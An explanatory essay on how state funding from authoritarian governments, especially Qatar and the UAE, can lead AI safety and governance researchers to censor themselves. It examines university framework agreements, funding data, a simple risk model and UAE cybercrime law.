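# Self-censorship risks for AI safety research at institutions funded by authoritarian states

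## How state funding can lead researchers to censor themselves

Self-censorship means withholding a question, finding or opinion for fear of a penalty, without being ordered to. It can happen in any workplace, but it is a particular worry in research funded by a government that punishes its critics, because the same state may control a researcher's salary and right to live in the country, and may have the power to arrest her.

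Several authoritarian governments fund local campuses run by foreign universities, new universities of their own, and institutes shared with foreign partners. Some of these institutions do AI research, including work on safety and governance. AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, for example by testing them for dangerous behaviour or keeping them under human control. AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions and politics that determine how people build and use AI. Either can produce conclusions that a government dislikes, for instance about its surveillance cameras. But most of the documented evidence of self-censorship comes from foreign-run campuses and from scholars who study a region's politics and society. Whether AI researchers also censor themselves is largely a matter of inference.

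### Self-censorship, agenda-setting and bans

Academic freedom is the freedom to choose research questions, teach, publish and speak without punishment by the state or an employer. The standard international text is a 1997 UNESCO recommendation. *A Look at the UNESCO Recommendation*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers, reprints the key paragraph, which gives academics a right to "freedom in carrying out research and disseminating and publishing the results thereof" and says they should be able to work "without fear of repression by the state or any other source". Because this standard includes freedom from fear, a university that has never punished anyone can still fall short of it if its staff expect to be punished for their work.

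Self-censorship leaves the decision with the researcher and often leaves no written record. When a ministry or a dean bans a study outright, there is usually evidence, such as a rule or a refusal letter. Self-censorship at the first stage, when the researcher decides what to study, is called topic avoidance.

Journalists know the habit well. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey by the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, describe media self-censorship as a way to pre-empt direct censorship or persecution when a government tightens its grip. They found it growing in 39 countries over the past decade. (That count covers the media, not universities.)

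Agenda-setting is a funder's influence on what people study through its priorities, hiring and grants. A funder can do this without threatening anyone. If a ministry pays for thirty posts in Arabic language models and none in the police use of AI, researchers will work on language models. Every funder does some of this, including democratic governments and companies. The Academic Freedom Index (2026), which rates countries using the judgements of 2,357 scholars, lists leadership appointments, conditional funding and restrictions on hiring or research content among the ways a government can control a university "even without overt repression". Across 179 countries, its ratings for universities' self-government and for academics' freedom to research and teach correlate at 0.91. This may overstate the link, because country experts supply both ratings, and an expert with a low opinion of a country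 may mark it down on both.

A researcher who drops a topic is censoring herself if she would return to it once the possible penalty disappeared. If she would still work on whatever attracts grants, the cause is agenda-setting instead. An outsider can't tell the two apart from a publication list, because the same gap would appear in either case, or if nobody in the lab was interested in the topic.

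### Which governments count as authoritarian

Nord and colleagues sort countries into four types: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basic freedoms such as freedom of expression and association. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are too unfair, or its freedoms too weak, for it to count as a democracy. On this measure, a government is authoritarian if its country is either type of autocracy. At the end of 2025, 92 countries were autocracies and 87 were democracies. China, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are all closed autocracies, and none is a borderline case.

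Other countries are harder to classify. Twenty-one are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could put them on either side. Rating bodies also disagree. V-Dem classifies Singapore, India and the Philippines as electoral autocracies. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) gives Singapore 48 points out of 100 and rates it "Partly Free". The Economist Intelligence Unit calls India and the Philippines "flawed democracies", according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). For a lab in one of these countries, it makes more sense to look directly at what the state can do to the lab's staff than to rely on the label.

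A country's type of government does not determine its level of academic freedom. The Academic Freedom Index puts Qatar, China and Saudi Arabia in the bottom tenth of countries and the UAE in the next tenth. But it also puts the United States, which V-Dem still classifies as a democracy, in the same band as Singapore, between 30 and 40 per cent from the bottom. Between 2019 and 2025, the American score for university autonomy fell from 3.3 to 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 4. Anyone who compares a Gulf campus with its American parent university is therefore using a standard that has changed.

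### Three kinds of institution

A branch campus awards the degrees of a university based in another country. The best-known cluster of these campuses is Education City in Doha, which Qatar's state-backed foundation for education and science started in 1995. *Challenges and Opportunities for American Branch Campuses in the Gulf* (Mosaad) lists six American universities there in the mid-2010s: Texas A&M, Northwestern, Virginia Commonwealth, Georgetown, Cornell's medical college and Carnegie Mellon, whose strength is computer science. Texas A&M's governing board voted in 2024 to close its campus by 2028. Similar purpose-built districts have appeared across Asia, some with the promise of low costs for the visiting university. *Are international hubs the key to a flourishing branch campus?* (Skillen, 2026) notes that Stanford is the latest university to pull out.

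New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, illustrates how dependent on state funding a branch campus can become. *The Problem With Overseas Campuses*, Reichman's 2018 post on Academe Blog, repeats a figure from the campus's student newspaper that more than 99 per cent of the campus's revenue came from UAE grants. The figure is old and third-hand, but if it is roughly right, the campus could hardly survive a quarrel with its host state, which gives its managers their own reasons for caution, separate from those of individual researchers. The contract between the university and its funder determines how much protection managers and researchers have.

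A national research university belongs outright to the host state and awards its own degrees. Examples are the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, which is named after the president of the United Arab Emirates and has links to state firms, and the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Both recruit heavily abroad. Their staff have no home campus in another country to appeal to, unlike professors at a foreign university's branch campus.

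In a joint institute, a foreign university and a local one share control. The University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua University in Beijing set one up in Shenzhen, China, in the mid-2010s, with support from the city government. Berkeley has since moved to give up its stake. A researcher in such an institute may have to satisfy two universities with different ideas of what she can publish.

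How restrictive any of these places looks depends on what it is compared with. A reader who replied to Reichman argued that American campuses improve repressive countries, because colleges the UAE created on its own would have far less freedom. That may well be true, but the campuses could still have less freedom than their home universities. The reader's condition was that universities get written protection for academic freedom and walk away if they cannot.

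### How much money is involved

The most complete public figures on foreign funding of universities come from the United States, where Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities that receive federal aid to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. No other democracy has a comparable database, according to *Dictators and Diplomas*, published by the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group.

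For 2025, the U.S. Department of Education published more than 8,300 transactions between universities and foreign sources, worth over $5.2 billion. Qatar was the largest source, at over $1.1 billion, followed by the United Kingdom with $633 million and China with $528 million. Saudi Arabia was seventh with $285 million. Qatar, China and Saudi Arabia together supplied more than a third of the total. Higher Ed Dive reported that by May 2026 the cumulative total on the department's online dashboard had reached $72 billion, including $8.8 billion from Qatar and $6.8 billion from China. These figures go back to 1986, but universities reported most of the money after 2019.

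Most of the Qatari money has gone to universities with campuses in Doha. *US Education Department's New Database Reveals Qatar Ranks as Top Foreign Funder* (Walker, 2026) lists $2.3 billion for Cornell, $1 billion for Carnegie Mellon, $992.8 million for Texas A&M and $971.1 million for Georgetown, together about four fifths of the $6.6 billion then on record for Qatar. *New Portal Reveals GU's Foreign Contracts, Gifts Amid Federal Scrutiny* (Jamil, 2026) puts Georgetown's total foreign income from 1992 to 2025 at almost $1.5 billion, so Qatar accounts for roughly two thirds of it.

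These totals are a poor guide to influence. They mix state money with private money, and the dashboard omits what each payment was for, so a contract to run a medical school looks the same as a grant to an AI lab. Scholars quoted in Times Higher Education's *Enhanced monitoring ‘politicising’ college donations from Qatar* (2026) called the exercise "crude". Donors are also often anonymous, because the law requires universities to report only the country of a foreign source that is not a government (Quinn, *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities’ Foreign Funders*, 2026). The department published 92 names in the summer of 2026 and planned to release many more, but a federal judge blocked the plan in November.

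The database also covers only American universities, so it leaves out what Abu Dhabi spends on MBZUAI and what Saudi Arabia spends on KAUST. Nobody can work out from these figures how much money from authoritarian states goes into AI research, let alone into AI safety.

### Five points at which a researcher can hold back

In a hypothetical case, a postdoc works in a state-funded lab, meaning a university, campus or institute that gets most of its money from an authoritarian government or a body it controls. She wonders whether the local police's face-recognition cameras misidentify migrant workers more often than citizens. Migrant labour is a sensitive subject in the Gulf. Mosaad recounts that in 2015 the UAE barred Andrew Ross, an NYU professor who had criticised its treatment of migrant workers.

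The researcher can first censor herself when she chooses her question. She might study errors in face recognition generally, using public photographs, and never mention the police to anyone.

If she does take up the question, she needs data. The police hold the error records, and requesting them would reveal to the authorities what she is working on. If she decides not to ask, her paper will list "lack of access to operational data" among its limitations, which is accurate but rather misleading, because she never requested the data.

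Suppose she gets the records anyway and finds a large difference. She can still obscure it in her wording. "Accuracy varied across demographic groups in one deployed system" is true but leaves out the country, the police and the migrants.

The next point at which a researcher might censor herself is *publishing*. She might delay the paper until she has left the country, choose an obscure workshop, or cut the one table that shows the size of the gap. The last point is *speaking in public*, since a researcher who has published everything can still decline to discuss it with a journalist.

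Researchers who censor themselves by avoiding a question may leave no trace, whereas later choices, such as leaving out a result, tend to leave some, such as an earlier draft or a co-author who remembers the missing table. Cautious researchers also have the most reason to censor themselves when choosing a question, because if they expect to withhold a result, they would do better not to spend a year finding it. The least visible form of self-censorship may therefore also be the most common, though this is an inference from incentives, not an observation.

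### A simple model of the choice

A numerical example illustrates how the chance and severity of a penalty affect the same postdoc's decision. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured the quantities. Suppose the sensitive project is worth 10 to her if she isn't penalized, and a safe one is worth 8. If *p* is the chance of a penalty and *C* is the harm it would do her, the sensitive project is worth 10 − *pC* on average. She drops it once *pC* exceeds 2, or equivalently, once *p* exceeds 2/*C*.

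Suppose publishing a sensitive result is worth 2 units to a researcher. A visiting professor with a secure job elsewhere might lose 20 units if the host state cut the visit short, so publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 2/20, or 10%. A postdoc whose residence permit depends on her job would lose both her income and her home if she were dismissed. If that loss is 100 units, her limit is 2%.

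| Chance of a penalty | Sensitive project, visitor | Sensitive project, postdoc | Safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | 9 | 8 |
| 2% | 9.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 15% | 7 | −5 | 8 |

When the chance is 5%, the visitor goes ahead and the postdoc does not, even though they agree about the risk and the value of the work.

The researcher's decision depends on how likely she thinks punishment is, and one known dismissal among forty researchers in her position suggests a 2.5% chance, which is already above 2%. The state therefore does not need to punish often, as long as the penalty is heavy and people hear about it.

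Vague limits make a rare punishment deter more research. Suppose the state would punish exactly one of twenty sensitive projects. If it announces which one, researchers drop that project and continue the other nineteen. If it announces nothing, each project carries a 5% risk, and postdocs drop them all. The state has then suppressed nineteen projects it would have tolerated, without punishing anyone, and the lab can truthfully report that it has no bans and no cases. A lab whose researchers were free would be expected to have the same clean record, so the record can't be used to tell whether researchers are censoring themselves out of fear.

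Unwritten limits of this kind appear in accounts of the Gulf campuses. Reichman quotes an article in which a former professor at Georgetown's Qatar campus describes "soft censorship". There were implicit red lines around sectarianism and criticism of the emir or of Islam, and they applied even in the classroom. This is one person's account, and it concerns teaching. The American and Canadian professors' associations warned in 2009 that where a host country restricts free speech, "faculty will censor themselves". The model helps to explain this prediction but does not confirm it.

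Mosaad spoke to a student at NYU Abu Dhabi who had met few restrictions and had heard bold discussions of labour and human rights. Mosaad also spoke to a former Education City administrator, who thought that government in the Gulf generally fostered self-censorship. Both accounts could be accurate, because a seminar discussion may carry much less risk than a publication, and a student sees only the projects that someone decided to pursue.

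In this model, agenda-setting can also reduce the fear needed to make researchers censor themselves. Suppose the funder offers a grant that raises the value of the safe project from 8 to 9.5. The gap is then 0.5, so the postdoc gives up the sensitive project at a 0.5% chance of a penalty. If the grant raises the safe project's value above 10, she switches without any threat. In practice, she may not know how much the money influenced her decision.

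She could also do the study but censor the wording. At a 5% risk, the full version is worth 5 to her. A version that leaves out the country and the police might be worth 9 before accounting for risk, and 8.5 after accounting for a 0.5% risk. If so, she would choose it over both the full version and the safe project.

The model leaves out several influences, most obviously conviction. A postdoc who believes that the cameras are leading police to arrest the wrong people may value the project at 15, and she would then accept a risk of up to 7%. Loyalty can have the opposite effect. Someone who is grateful to the host state, or thinks its critics are unfair, may drop the topic without fear, which is not self-censorship. The people who care most about forbidden subjects may also never apply, so those who do apply may feel free.

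Concern for colleagues can lead even the researchers who seem safest to censor themselves. The visitor would lose 20, but a local co-author or a student might lose 100. If the visitor counts a colleague's loss half as much as their own, the total loss they consider rises from 20 to 70, and the highest risk they will accept falls from 10% to just under 3%.

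## Reading the agreement between a university and its state funder

A framework agreement is the main contract between a university and the body that funds its branch campus. Few of its clauses mention what a researcher may study, but many affect how heavy a penalty she could face or how likely she thinks one is. It helps to ask both what each clause lets the funder do and what someone working on the campus would conclude from it, because the answers often differ. Even a right the funder has never used can influence everyone who knows about it, though sometimes only managers do.

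The best-documented agreements come from Doha, where the Qatar Foundation pays for the American campuses. The foundation is legally a private non-profit, but the emir's mother chairs it. Virginia Commonwealth University handed over its contract because Virginia law makes it a public record, and Texas A&M released versions of its own after long disputes. In March 2026, the education committee of the US House of Representatives published nearly 900 pages on Georgetown and Northwestern, including their current framework agreements. *Higher Influence* (Mansour, 2026) quotes these agreements article by article. JINSA, an advocacy group, published it, and Mansour regards Qatar as an adversary of the United States, so readers may want to separate the quoted articles from the commentary.

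This record lacks the agreements for two campuses that do computing research, Carnegie Mellon's in Doha and New York University's in Abu Dhabi. Carnegie Mellon was one of four private universities that refused to show their Doha contracts to the Washington Post, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *Qataris say Texas A&M pact for Doha branch should remain secret*, a reprint of the Post's report from January 2016. The House committee's release included neither agreement. Both universities are private, so the state records laws that made the Virginia and Texas contracts public ordinarily don't cover them. Anyone who wants to judge either campus has to ask the university for its agreement, which may not resemble the others, because the known agreements differ a great deal.

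### Research priorities

The 2021 Texas A&M agreement gave the funder, the Qatar Foundation, the most power over research. It emphasised "issues of interest to the State of Qatar", as Muñoz reported for the news site Texas Scorecard, and the research priorities of Qatar and the foundation. The foundation was to provide the "strategic direction, scope, and priorities" of the research programme and approve its plans and budgets. The conservative outlet Campus Reform obtained a copy of the contract. Its article based on that copy, *Texas A&M gave state-led Qatar Foundation broad control over research*, adds that the programme had to be "aligned" with Qatar's national research fund. The foundation would also monitor progress towards benchmarks agreed by both sides.

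Campus Reform describes this section as new in 2021, but the foundation already had approval over budgets and business plans under the 2014 contract, according to *Texas university gets $76 million each year to operate in Qatar* in the Fort Worth Business Press, also reprinted from the Post.

With these powers, a funder can refuse money for a line of work without giving a reason or threatening anyone's job. It can't forbid a topic outright, because an "emphasis" leaves room for other work. Suppose the postdoc who wants to study errors in police face-recognition cameras works under such a clause. The cameras' error rate is surely an issue of interest to the state, but the foundation decides whether it is a *priority*, and to get a budget she would have to include the project in a plan that the foundation's officials read.

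If a clause in the agreement lets officials read research plans, a researcher might call a sensitive topic "robustness of biometric systems" or leave it out. She might do this to get funding, which would be agenda-setting by the funder, or because she fears what officials would do after reading the plan, which would be self-censorship.

Outside money would not necessarily help her. In 2020, the US Department of Education reported finding emails in which a Texas A&M administrator told a professor that the foundation "must be consulted" before the campus made further research agreements with outside bodies in the Gulf. The rule therefore predates the 2021 contract, and it apparently would not have covered a grant from Europe or the United States.

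The passages Mansour quotes from the Georgetown and Northwestern agreements do not give the foundation comparable power over research. O'Neil (2024), answering the House committee on Northwestern's behalf, wrote that the 2016 agreement leaves the university "full authority" over research, curriculum, admissions and the choice of leaders.

Georgetown's wording is less clear. Article 3.1 gives it "full operational control" over a list of areas that includes faculty, students, staff and curriculum, but Mansour's quotation omits the fourth item and does not mention research. Georgetown's interim president also did not mention research when he told Congress what the university controls "by contractual obligation" (Groves (2025), in *House Committee on Education and Workforce Testimony*). A university spokesperson did include research in a 2026 statement to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.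 Someone considering a research job should look for the word "research" in this clause, because a university can control all the teaching on a campus and still need the funder's approval for a laboratory's budget.

### Ownership of results

Under the Texas A&M agreement, the foundation owned "the entire right, title, and interest" in technology and intellectual property developed at the campus, except for work by outsiders who had used no foundation money. The Free Press' *How Texas A&M's Deal with Qatar 'Puts American Security at Risk'* quotes the clause from a contract dated 25 May 2021. Exchange Monitor's *Qatar owns all research done at Texas A&M's Qatari campus* dates the contract to 2014, so the clause may be older than the research section. The Free Press notes that such arrangements are common at large American research universities. There, however, the university is usually the owner.

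Under article 12.2.2, Georgetown and the foundation jointly own intellectual property created in Doha, apart from a set of traditional academic works. Where Georgetown is responsible for selling or licensing the results, it must do so in a way that promotes "Qatar's knowledge based economy", for example by requiring a licensee to manufacture in Qatar.

Another article covers inventions that the US government helped pay for. If Georgetown wants to agree different ownership terms with another party, it must get the foundation's written approval or follow procedures the foundation has approved in advance. If it does neither, the foundation becomes a co-owner. Where American law forbids that, the foundation receives a free worldwide licence, which it can sublicense.

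Critics of these clauses mostly worry about national security, because Qatar might acquire sensitive technology and share it. For self-censorship, it matters more whether an owner can stop a researcher from publishing. Owning a patent doesn't by itself let anyone suppress a paper, and Georgetown's exception for academic works presumably covers papers. But if the postdoc wrote a program to test face-recognition systems for errors on migrant workers' faces, the foundation would own it under the Texas A&M terms and could ordinarily refuse to let others release it. She could still report the finding, but nobody else could easily rerun the test.

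AI safety research depends heavily on shared code and test data, so an ownership clause could restrict it more than it restricts history or political theory. This is an inference from how ownership usually works. Neither The Free Press nor Mansour cites a case in which the foundation blocked a release.

A clause that lets the funder see a paper before the researcher submits it would threaten publication more directly. Companies often ask for this so that they can file patents first, and a short fixed delay is fairly harmless. An open-ended right to object would be much worse. Mansour's list of the foundation's powers at Georgetown and Northwestern includes no such right, and Mansour had good reason to mention one.

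### Deans, advisers and job security

Georgetown must "consult with the Qatar Foundation" while reviewing and selecting candidates for dean and associate dean, and so must Northwestern. Article 3.1 lets the university decide which other faculty to hire. Each campus also has a Joint Advisory Board. The university and the foundation each appoint three members and can jointly choose up to three more. The board reviews the annual budget, advises on courses, comments on strategic plans and candidates for dean, and is the first place to take a dispute. Georgetown's agreement calls the board's role "advisory and non-binding in nature". Legally, the university can appoint a dean over the foundation's objection.

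Mansour argues that the board is more effective because it lacks formal power. Unlike a veto, its advice leaves no record for which the foundation could be held to account, and a university that knows who funds it will avoid proposing anyone likely to cause trouble. On this view, a scholar who criticises Qatar's regional policy is unlikely to be selected when the foundation takes part in the process.

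This is plausible, but Mansour names no candidate whom it happened to. The argument also fits every possible outcome, since both an objection from the foundation and its silence would count as evidence of control. A better test would compare many years of shortlists for deans in Doha with the eventual appointments, and check whether candidates who had written critically about Qatar were appointed less often. The universities presumably have these records.

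The effect on a postdoc is indirect. She may suspect that her dean is someone the foundation found acceptable, and so expect little help from the dean in a dispute with the state. A professor who hopes to become a dean has a more personal reason for caution, because the foundation may have a say in the appointment.

Her own terms of employment probably matter more. The Texas Tribune (2012) reported that the foundation "was not comfortable with the notion of tenure", so Texas A&M's professors in Doha had rolling contracts, with a guaranteed period of employment that could grow. To remove a tenured professor, a university normally has to show cause. With a fixed or rolling contract, it can let the guarantee run out without giving a reason, which makes a penalty easier to impose and harder to prove. The protection such a contract gives depends on how many years it guarantees and who decides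 on renewal.

### Local law and customs

Under Northwestern's agreement, employees, students, faculty, families, contractors and agents "shall be subject to the applicable laws ...", as reprinted in Hot Air's *Northwestern's Contract With Qatar Forbids School From Criticizing Regime* (2025). Washington Free Beacon's *Georgetown 'Islamophobia' Initiative Required To 'Consult' With Qatar on Guest Speakers* reports that the House committee found the same duty in Georgetown's agreement, along with a duty to "respect the cultural, religious and social customs of the State of Qatar".

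(Hot Air's headline goes further than these words. Neither clause mentions criticism of the government, although a Qatari law against it would be among the laws that staff have to obey.)

Anyone in Doha has to obey Qatari law, whatever her employer has signed. But a university that has also agreed by contract to obey the law has its own reason to worry, since an employee's offence might put it in breach. Managers could then ask her to drop a risky statement long before a prosecutor took any interest. In August 2025, congressional staff asked Northwestern's outgoing president, Michael Schill, whether the Doha campus operates in accordance with all Qatari laws. Schill, who probably had no other answer he could give, replied, "I believe it has to," in the exchange that Reason (2025) published.

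Respect for customs is a vaguer duty. A lawyer can look up a statute, but the quoted words do not define the customs or name anyone to decide what violates them. Even a well-meaning dean couldn't tell researchers exactly where the limit was. A paper on camera errors breaks no obvious custom, but one that tests whether a chatbot gives disrespectful answers about Islam might, because it would have to print the answers.

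The clause may also apply more broadly than anyone intended. It names Northwestern as well as its Qatar campus. The word "applicable" presumably limits the legal duty to people in Qatar, but the quoted words don't limit the duty to respect customs in the same way. Read literally, that duty would cover a professor in Illinois. This reading seems unlikely to prevail in a dispute, though it could still worry a cautious administrator. The mention of families is a more practical concern, since a researcher might reasonably wonder whether her husband's social media posts could cause trouble for her employer.

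A reader has to weigh any promise of academic freedom against these duties. The 2014 Texas A&M contract required the Doha campus to follow the academic freedom standards "observed at the main campus". The strength of such a promise depends partly on which clause takes priority in a conflict. If the whole agreement is subject to local law, the promise covers only what that law already allows.

Even a promise that came first could bind only the university and the foundation, not the police. It could still be useful, for instance by stopping the foundation from demanding that the university dismiss someone whose work was lawful but embarrassing.

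### Confidentiality and the Texas A&M contract

Staff can't take much reassurance from a promise they have never read. If only managers have seen the agreement, staff depend on the managers' account of what the funder will tolerate, and a nervous manager may describe narrower limits than the contract sets. The Qatar Foundation has worked hard to keep its agreements private. In 2015, its lawyers told the Texas attorney general that it kept the agreements' operational and financial details "in strict confidence", and that releasing the Texas A&M contract "would cause substantial competitive harm".

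Texas A&M opened its Doha campus in 2003, but the Post published details of a contract only in 2016. That contract dated from January 2014, so it had been secret for about two years. In August 2015, after an earlier request that the foundation did not oppose, the attorney general had ordered the university to release at least some of the same material. The foundation did object when the Post made its own request that November. The Texas Attorney General (2016) rejected the foundation's arguments on 11 February, partly because it had failed to protect the material the first time, and partly because the public has an interest in the terms of contracts with state agencies.

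The next dispute lasted much longer. In May 2018, the Zachor Legal Institute, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, asked Texas A&M for a summary of the money it had received from Qatar since 2013. The attorney general told the university to hide donors' identities and release the rest, including contract payments. In October 2018 the foundation sued to stop the release, claiming among other things that the information was a trade secret. Zachor's later request for correspondence led to a conflicting ruling that the university should withhold it. The appeal court's opinion describes these events. De la Fuente (2021) attached a copy to a filing in an unrelated case, *City of Georgetown, Texas v. Terrill W. Putnam*.

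A trial judge dismissed the foundation's suit in January 2020. The Texas Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in April 2021 (*Qatar Foundation for Education, Science and Community Development v. Zachor Legal Institute*), deciding only that the foundation had a right to sue, not whether the records should stay secret. A judge ordered their release in March 2023, almost five years after the first request, according to Judicial Watch, the activist group that represented Zachor. The records showed that Qatar had given the university more than $522 million between January 2013 and May 2018. The university also produced contracts.

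By early 2024, Zachor had shown the 2021 agreement to a reporter for The Free Press.

Other requests during these years had mixed results. The Texas Attorney General (2020) rejected the foundation's trade-secret claim for much of the contract information but let the university withhold portions whose release would harm the foundation commercially. The Texas Attorney General (2022) again ordered a partial release. A contract released in part may therefore be missing clauses that the two sides agreed to.

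Confidentiality can also restrict research directly, usually through smaller contracts. In February 2014, Northwestern's Qatar campus signed a confidentiality agreement with Al Jazeera, the broadcaster that the Qatari state funds. The agreement covered the network's "projects, strategy, research etc." and was subject to Qatari law. Suppose the Doha police gave the postdoc their error records under similar terms. She would have the data she needed but might be unable to publish her findings. This would be an ordinary contractual ban, but the prospect of signing such an agreement could lead her to choose a different question at the start.

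### Governing law and termination

New York law governs Georgetown's framework agreement and English law governs Northwestern's. Both agreements require disputes to go to arbitration in London, so the foundation can't take a dispute over the main contract to a court in its own country. Mansour thinks this protection covers only the main contract, because the university accepted Qatari law for day-to-day matters such as local employment. However, Mansour's example is the agreement with Al Jazeera, and an employment contract would be better evidence.

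A researcher who reads that New York law governs the framework agreement might overestimate her protection, because the only parties to it are the university and the foundation. If the foundation broke a promise of academic freedom, the university could begin an arbitration, but she ordinarily could not. The university might decide against arbitration in order to keep the campus. She can enforce her own employment contract, so she needs to know which country's law and courts apply to it.

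Termination clauses determine how quickly a university could lose its funding after a dispute. Mansour reports that the foundation can end either agreement on thirty days' notice without giving a reason, though the report does not quote the clause. Texas A&M, by contrast, announced that termination would take four years under its contract. Georgetown signed a ten-year renewal in April 2025, according to the university's *Georgetown Renews Its Campus in Doha, Qatar on 20th Anniversary*. If Mansour is right about the notice period, the foundation does not have to pay for the full ten years.

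Either contract would normally last longer than a postdoc's two-year job. Under the four-year rule, she could still finish the job even if she published in her first year and the foundation ended the agreement the next day. Under the thirty-day rule, the funding could stop before a journal had found reviewers for her paper. Students would need to complete their degrees, so a reader should check whether the funder has to keep paying until they do.

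Closing a campus over one paper would also hurt the foundation, which would lose degrees for its citizens and much of the prestige it had paid for, so the threat is not very credible for a minor offence. It becomes more credible in a public scandal, and a manager may not know in advance which papers could cause one. In the Texas A&M case, the university ended the agreement, not the foundation.

The university also has its own money at stake. Texas A&M's management fee, paid on top of its expenses, was $8.2 million in the 2014 financial year. Georgetown's fee grew by roughly a quarter between 2019 and 2025, to $7.6 million, according to the committee figures that Hidabroot reports. The foundation also gives Northwestern's Qatar support office in the United States $1.5 million a year. None of these sums is a large part of a major university's budget, but they give administrators on the main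 campus a reason to keep the relationship going.

### The foreign ministry's grant to Georgetown

The committee's release also included a shorter contract for work in Washington. On 13 June 2024, Qatar's foreign ministry agreed to give $630,000 to Georgetown's Bridge Initiative, a research project on Islamophobia, in three yearly payments of $210,000. Researchers in Washington don't need a Qatari residence permit, so the grant shows what a state can ask for when it lacks most of its legal power over staff.

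Under the grant, the ministry "may not direct the Bridge Initiative's research, scholarship, or teaching", and nothing in the agreement restricts academic freedom. Georgetown must organise international conferences every year on "the Globalization of Islamophobia" and similar themes. When planning them, it must consult the Islam and Muslims Initiative, a separate project that the ministry supports, and "consider recommendations regarding sessions, themes, and speakers". The ministry can also audit how Georgetown spends the money.

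Mansour calls this "a predetermination of what kind of scholarship can be produced", which is stronger than the agreement's wording supports. The duty to consult covers conferences, and Georgetown may reject the ministry's recommendations after considering them. Still, the ministry chose the subject and the type of event, and it gained a regular chance to suggest speakers. This is agenda-setting in the sense used here. The yearly payments could add some pressure, because organisers who wanted a renewal would have reason not to disappoint the ministry.

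In May 2026, a lawyer asked the Justice Department to investigate, calling the events "simply the presentation of speakers deemed acceptable to Qatar" (The Washington Times, 2026). Supporting that claim would require knowing whom the Qatari project recommended, whom it advised against, and what Georgetown did in response.

A ministry could offer an AI safety centre the same terms. The centre's researchers would be free to write what they liked about police surveillance, but the centre would consult the ministry about its annual conference and then choose a different topic. A junior researcher who noticed that critics of surveillance never appeared on the programme might conclude that the centre did not value such criticism.

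### Control or autonomy

Mansour argues that the agreements publicly promise independence in an autonomy clause, then take it back in later clauses that set conditions. The House committee's Republican majority staff concluded that American campuses in the Middle East "struggle to uphold free speech principles", according to the press release that ConservativeHQ reposted. They also argued that Georgetown's campus gives Qatar's government influence in the United States. Georgetown and Northwestern point to the clauses that give them control over hiring, teaching and admissions. Northwestern added that it knew of no case in the previous decade of Qatar's government arresting or threatening its students or faculty.

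Some of these claims can be checked against the wording alone.

| Claim | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation could direct research at Texas A&M's campus | It provides "strategic direction, scope, and priorities" and approves budgets | Yes |
| Georgetown and Northwestern control ordinary hiring and teaching | Each has "full operational control" or nearly identical terms | Yes, on paper |
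| The foundation can veto their deans | The university must consult it | No formal veto |
| The ministry may direct the Bridge Initiative's research | The grant forbids this | No, but it chose the conference theme |
| Researchers avoid topics because of these terms | None | Needs evidence from researchers |

For some clauses, the universities' conduct is a better guide than the wording. Georgetown's agreement sets a goal that 60 per cent of students in Doha should be Qatari citizens, which Mansour calls "functionally binding". But Groves told Congress in 2025 that roughly a third of the students were Qatari, and the foundation renewed the agreement despite the shortfall. At least one clause that Mansour regards as a means of control therefore seems to have been rather weak in practice.

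Northwestern also ended its partnership with Al Jazeera, which the Qatari state funds, in July 2024. This supports O'Neil's statement that the university is free to drop outside partners, but the decision came after members of Congress had questioned Northwestern's president about the partnership. The case is evidence that Northwestern can act against Qatari wishes under strong American pressure, but a researcher with an awkward finding would not usually have support from Congress.

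A funder can also influence a university without using the contract. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Qatar Foundation asked the American campuses to "be aligned and in touch" about their official communications, according to emails that the committee published and the Washington Free Beacon reported on. On 17 October, a foundation official asked university representatives for "information sharing and no surprises". Hours later, the dean of Northwestern's Qatar campus refused to sign a university statement criticising one of the campus's professors for comments about the attack.

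The timing doesn't prove that the call caused the refusal, since a dean might protect a professor's right to speak for other reasons. But the foundation made the request even though nothing Mansour quotes from the framework agreements gives it a say over university statements. Someone assessing a lab should therefore ask its managers what the funder has requested by phone and email, and how they replied.

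## Checking local law, visas and who can be punished

A university's promise not to dismiss a researcher for her findings doesn't stop the host state from refusing to renew her residence permit, barring her return after a conference abroad, or using the police against her. The state keeps these powers whatever the framework agreement contains, so anyone assessing a lab also needs to know the local criminal and immigration law and how officials have used it against academics.

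### Laws that could reach a researcher

If the postdoc with the question about police cameras works in Abu Dhabi, the law that should worry her most is the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021), in force since January 2022. Under Article 7, anyone who acquires, keeps or publishes confidential government data without permission faces at least seven years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 3 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $817,000). Data is confidential if people need permission to see it or pass it on, which presumably covers the police's error records. Even if she had permission to see the records, she would also need permission to publish them.

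To avoid the police, she might use an online form to ask migrant workers whether the cameras had ever misidentified them. Article 47 makes it a crime to run an online survey without a permit. The penalty is prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams, or both, rising to at least three years in prison if she meant to harm the country's interests. Article 52 covers false news and reports "contrary to what has been announced officially". On a literal reading, if the police had announced that their cameras were accurate, reporting a correct finding that they weren't could be an offence.

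Researchers who test AI systems for weaknesses might also break the law against hacking. Its definition of hacking includes access that breaks the terms of a licence, and hacking a government system carries a sentence of three to fifteen years. "Government" includes any company in which the state holds at least a quarter of the capital. The law might therefore cover a researcher who breaks the terms of use of a state-owned firm's chatbot by getting it to behave dangerously. This is an inference from the wording, and none of the cases described below involved this kind of testing.

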